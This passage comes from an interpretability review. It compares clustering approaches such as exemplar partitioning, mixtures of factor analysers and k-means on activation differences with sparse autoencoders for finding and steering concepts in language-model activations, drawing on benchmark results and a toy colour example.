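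On a test of editing single facts, the regions scored 0.06 for changing the intended fact and 0.49 for leaving the others unchanged, an average of 0.28. An edit that changes nothing would score higher, and Korznikov and colleagues' much larger autoencoder scored 0.72 on a similar test.

Rumbelow also trained classifiers on the share of a text's tokens that fell into each region. With 203 regions, they averaged 78.6% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for classifiers trained on the original activations. With 20,295 regions, they reached 90.5% of the original accuracy. Guessing gets half the answers right on this kind of test, so that ratio understates the loss. The classifiers kept about 80% of the original improvement over guessing with 20,295 regions, and about 62% with 203.

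Exemplar partitioning and the autoencoder also produced mostly different directions. Rumbelow took the 100 tokens with the highest readings on each region's direction and the 100 that activated each latent most, and counted a match if more than half were the same. Even with 20,295 regions, only 6.7% of the latents had a match, and 11% of the regions matched a latent. But if a region and a latent both detect the same 10,000 tokens and rank them differently, their top 100 may hardly overlap, so the regions didn't necessarily miss the concepts of the other 93% of latents.

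### A colour that is always outweighed

Rumbelow used a small example to show a limit that remains even with more regions. Each prompt contained a number from 0 to 99 and two different colours from red, blue and yellow, in the form "40 (blue) red". Each of the six ordered pairs of colours appeared in 50 prompts. The activation vectors came from the last token, which was always the second colour.

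Exemplar partitioning found three regions at a high threshold, one for each final colour, and six at a lower threshold, one for each ordered pair of colours. It never found a region for "yellow in brackets" that included both red and blue as the final colour. In a version where yellow was never the final colour, yellow had no region of its own at any threshold and only divided the regions for the other two colours.

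The distances between activations explain this. Suppose the vectors R, B and Y for the three colours have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the final colour counts three times as much as the one in brackets. Then "(yellow) red" is 3R + Y, "(yellow) blue" is 3B + Y and "(blue) red" is 3R + B. The two vectors with yellow in brackets are 4.24 apart, but "(yellow) red" is only 1.41 from "(blue) red". A region around "(yellow) red" that is wide enough to include "(yellow) blue" therefore also includes "(blue) red", and a region small enough to exclude "(blue) red" also excludes "(yellow) blue".

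A sum could represent the bracketed colours with three atoms of their own. But Rumbelow did not train a sparse autoencoder on these prompts, and a sparsity penalty might favour one latent for each pair, as with red cubes.

A researcher who looks at a vector's distances to several regions can recover some of the information about the weaker colour that the nearest region leaves out. With three regions, the nearest one always belonged to the final colour, and the second nearest belonged to the colour in brackets. Recovering weaker concepts this way becomes harder when an activation vector contains dozens of them, because the second-nearest region may also reflect the strongest concept.

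### Directions inside regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine clusters with sums. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers, describes an activation vector as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the centroid of region k, the ten columns of Wₖ are directions that apply only inside that region, and z contains ten coefficients. In the colour example, the centroid could represent the final colour and the local directions the colour in brackets. However, the regions for red and blue would each need their own direction for yellow, and nothing in the model would link the two.

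Shafran and colleagues started from k-means centroids, then trained the centroids and local directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. They used 100 million vectors for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions.

Unlike k-means, this model allows regions to have different widths. Suppose one region is centred at 0 with a typical spread of 3, and another is centred at 4 with a spread of 0.3. The point 2.5 is closer to the second centre, so k-means assigns it to that centre. But the point is 0.8 spreads from the first centre and 5 spreads from the second, so the mixture assigns it to the first. This makes the model a more natural choice than k-means for data with uneven density, although the comparisons with autoencoders don't test that advantage separately.

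Some regions were narrow and mostly contained one word, such as "National", with local directions that separated the word's contexts. Others were broad, such as a region for films whose local directions separated genres. Increasing the number of regions made more of them narrow in Gemma, but most stayed broad in Llama even with 32,000. The right number of regions may therefore differ between language models.

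Shafran and colleagues also tested whether they could use the regions to change the models' output. Moving an activation vector towards a centroid usually worked better than using an autoencoder latent, and scores for relevance and coherence were typically about twice as high. In tests of locating where a model stores a particular piece of information, the mixture did better than large autoencoders. It also beat a strong method trained on labels in five of eight tasks.

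These results are impressive for a method that uses no labels, but the two ways of steering differ. Moving towards a centroid also removes part of the original vector, and moving all the way replaces it, as in the Qwen experiment. Steering with a latent usually adds its atom and keeps the original vector. The centroid might therefore do better partly because it keeps the vector close to real activations. The largest mixture is also a big dictionary, with 32,000 centroids and 320,000 local directions.

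Rotating all ten local directions within their subspace gives exactly the same model, so no single direction is special. Language model and human judges could usually describe the examples at the two ends of a direction, but another training run might find different directions in the same subspace.

One can also cluster an autoencoder's atoms instead of the activations. Levinson (2026) did this on Gemma-2-9B in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* to find groups of latents that might together represent one variable.

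### Clustering differences

*The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) uses k-means to find directions that distinguish activations from each other. The method pairs activation vectors at random, subtracts one vector in each pair from the other and clusters the differences. The centroids are the candidate directions.

Subtraction can reveal a concept that is always outweighed by a stronger one. In the colour example, "(yellow) red" minus "(blue) red" leaves Y − B, because the stronger final colour, red, cancels out. One in six random pairs of prompts differs only in the bracketed colour. With more colours, Y − B would appear with many different final colours and could form its own cluster.

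Cornet and colleagues also weight the differences by skewness, or lopsidedness, which they measure by projecting all the activation vectors onto each difference. A difference gets a low weight if most of the projected values are near zero and a few are very large, because such differences otherwise dominate k-means and produce redundant clusters. This probably makes the dictionary more varied, but it may also make rare concepts harder to find, because a rare, strong concept would produce the same lopsided pattern.

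They compared this method with several sparse autoencoders on image, text and audio models. For each labelled property, they found the direction that predicted it with the lowest loss. This method was best in 13 of 20 tests. They then changed parts of the method while keeping 6,144 directions. The table shows the loss for identifying the artists of paintings with CLIP and names in text with DeBERTa, a language model. The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that the dictionary covers.

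| Method | Input | Loss, artists | Loss, names | Effective rank, artists | Effective rank, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | Activations | 0.0125 | 0.0839 | 96 | 184 |
| K-means, weighted | Activations | 0.0133 | 0.1184 | 24 | 15 |
| TopK autoencoder | Differences | 0.0134 | 0.1093 | 341 | 109 |
| K-means, unweighted | Differences | 0.0128 | 0.0841 | 18 | 6 |
| K-means, weighted | Differences | 0.0119 | 0.0665 | 124 | 182 |

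K-means on the activations themselves did worse than the TopK autoencoder, and its 6,144 centroids covered only about as much variety as 24 or 15 independent directions. A shared offset in the activations could produce this result by making the centroids point in similar directions. Subtracting one activation from another removes the offset, so k-means on activations with the mean subtracted would be a useful control.

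But an offset can't fully explain the results, because unweighted k-means on the differences also produced a very redundant dictionary after subtraction had removed the offset. The weighting accounted for much of the improvement, especially for names, where it reduced the loss from 0.0841 to 0.0665.

### Why the results differ

Clusters of activations were often recognisable in these studies. Results differed on whether centroids detect concepts better than latents, and differences in training data probably explain much of the variation. Rumbelow and Goldberg and colleagues found that ordinary clusters did better than public autoencoders. Cornet and colleagues trained the TopK autoencoder and k-means on the same activations, and k-means on the original vectors did worse. Beattie and colleagues trained both methods on the same image data and found that autoencoders detected far more classes.

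It also matters whether a test uses a cluster as a group, as Beattie and colleagues did, or as a direction. Rumbelow and Goldberg and colleagues used clusters as directions by measuring how far every token pointed towards a centroid, which lets a small cluster respond to inputs outside it.

Rumbelow's results show how large this effect can be. On SAEBench, membership in the best of 203 regions predicted a text's label with 64% accuracy, compared with 65% for the best single entry of the original activation vectors. With 5,129 regions, accuracy rose only to 66%. On AxBench, however, similarity to a region's centroid gave some of the best scores. The benchmarks use different concepts, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect exactly, but a centroid seems to be much more useful as a direction than for deciding which region a text belongs to.

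The number of clusters matters less when a test uses them as directions. On AxBench, 226 clusters scored 0.889, 5,796 scored 0.937 and 18,674 scored 0.930, so a moderately large set was enough, at least when labels were available to pick the right cluster.

Labels may also hide a practical weakness, because someone exploring an unfamiliar model has to guess what a candidate means from its exemplars without knowing which concept to look for. The autoencoder's low score of 0.755 on AxBench reflects this difficulty, because it was measured on the latents whose descriptions had supplied the concepts. Rumbelow did not run the equivalent test for regions, which would mean describing each region from its members and then checking whether it detects the described concept.
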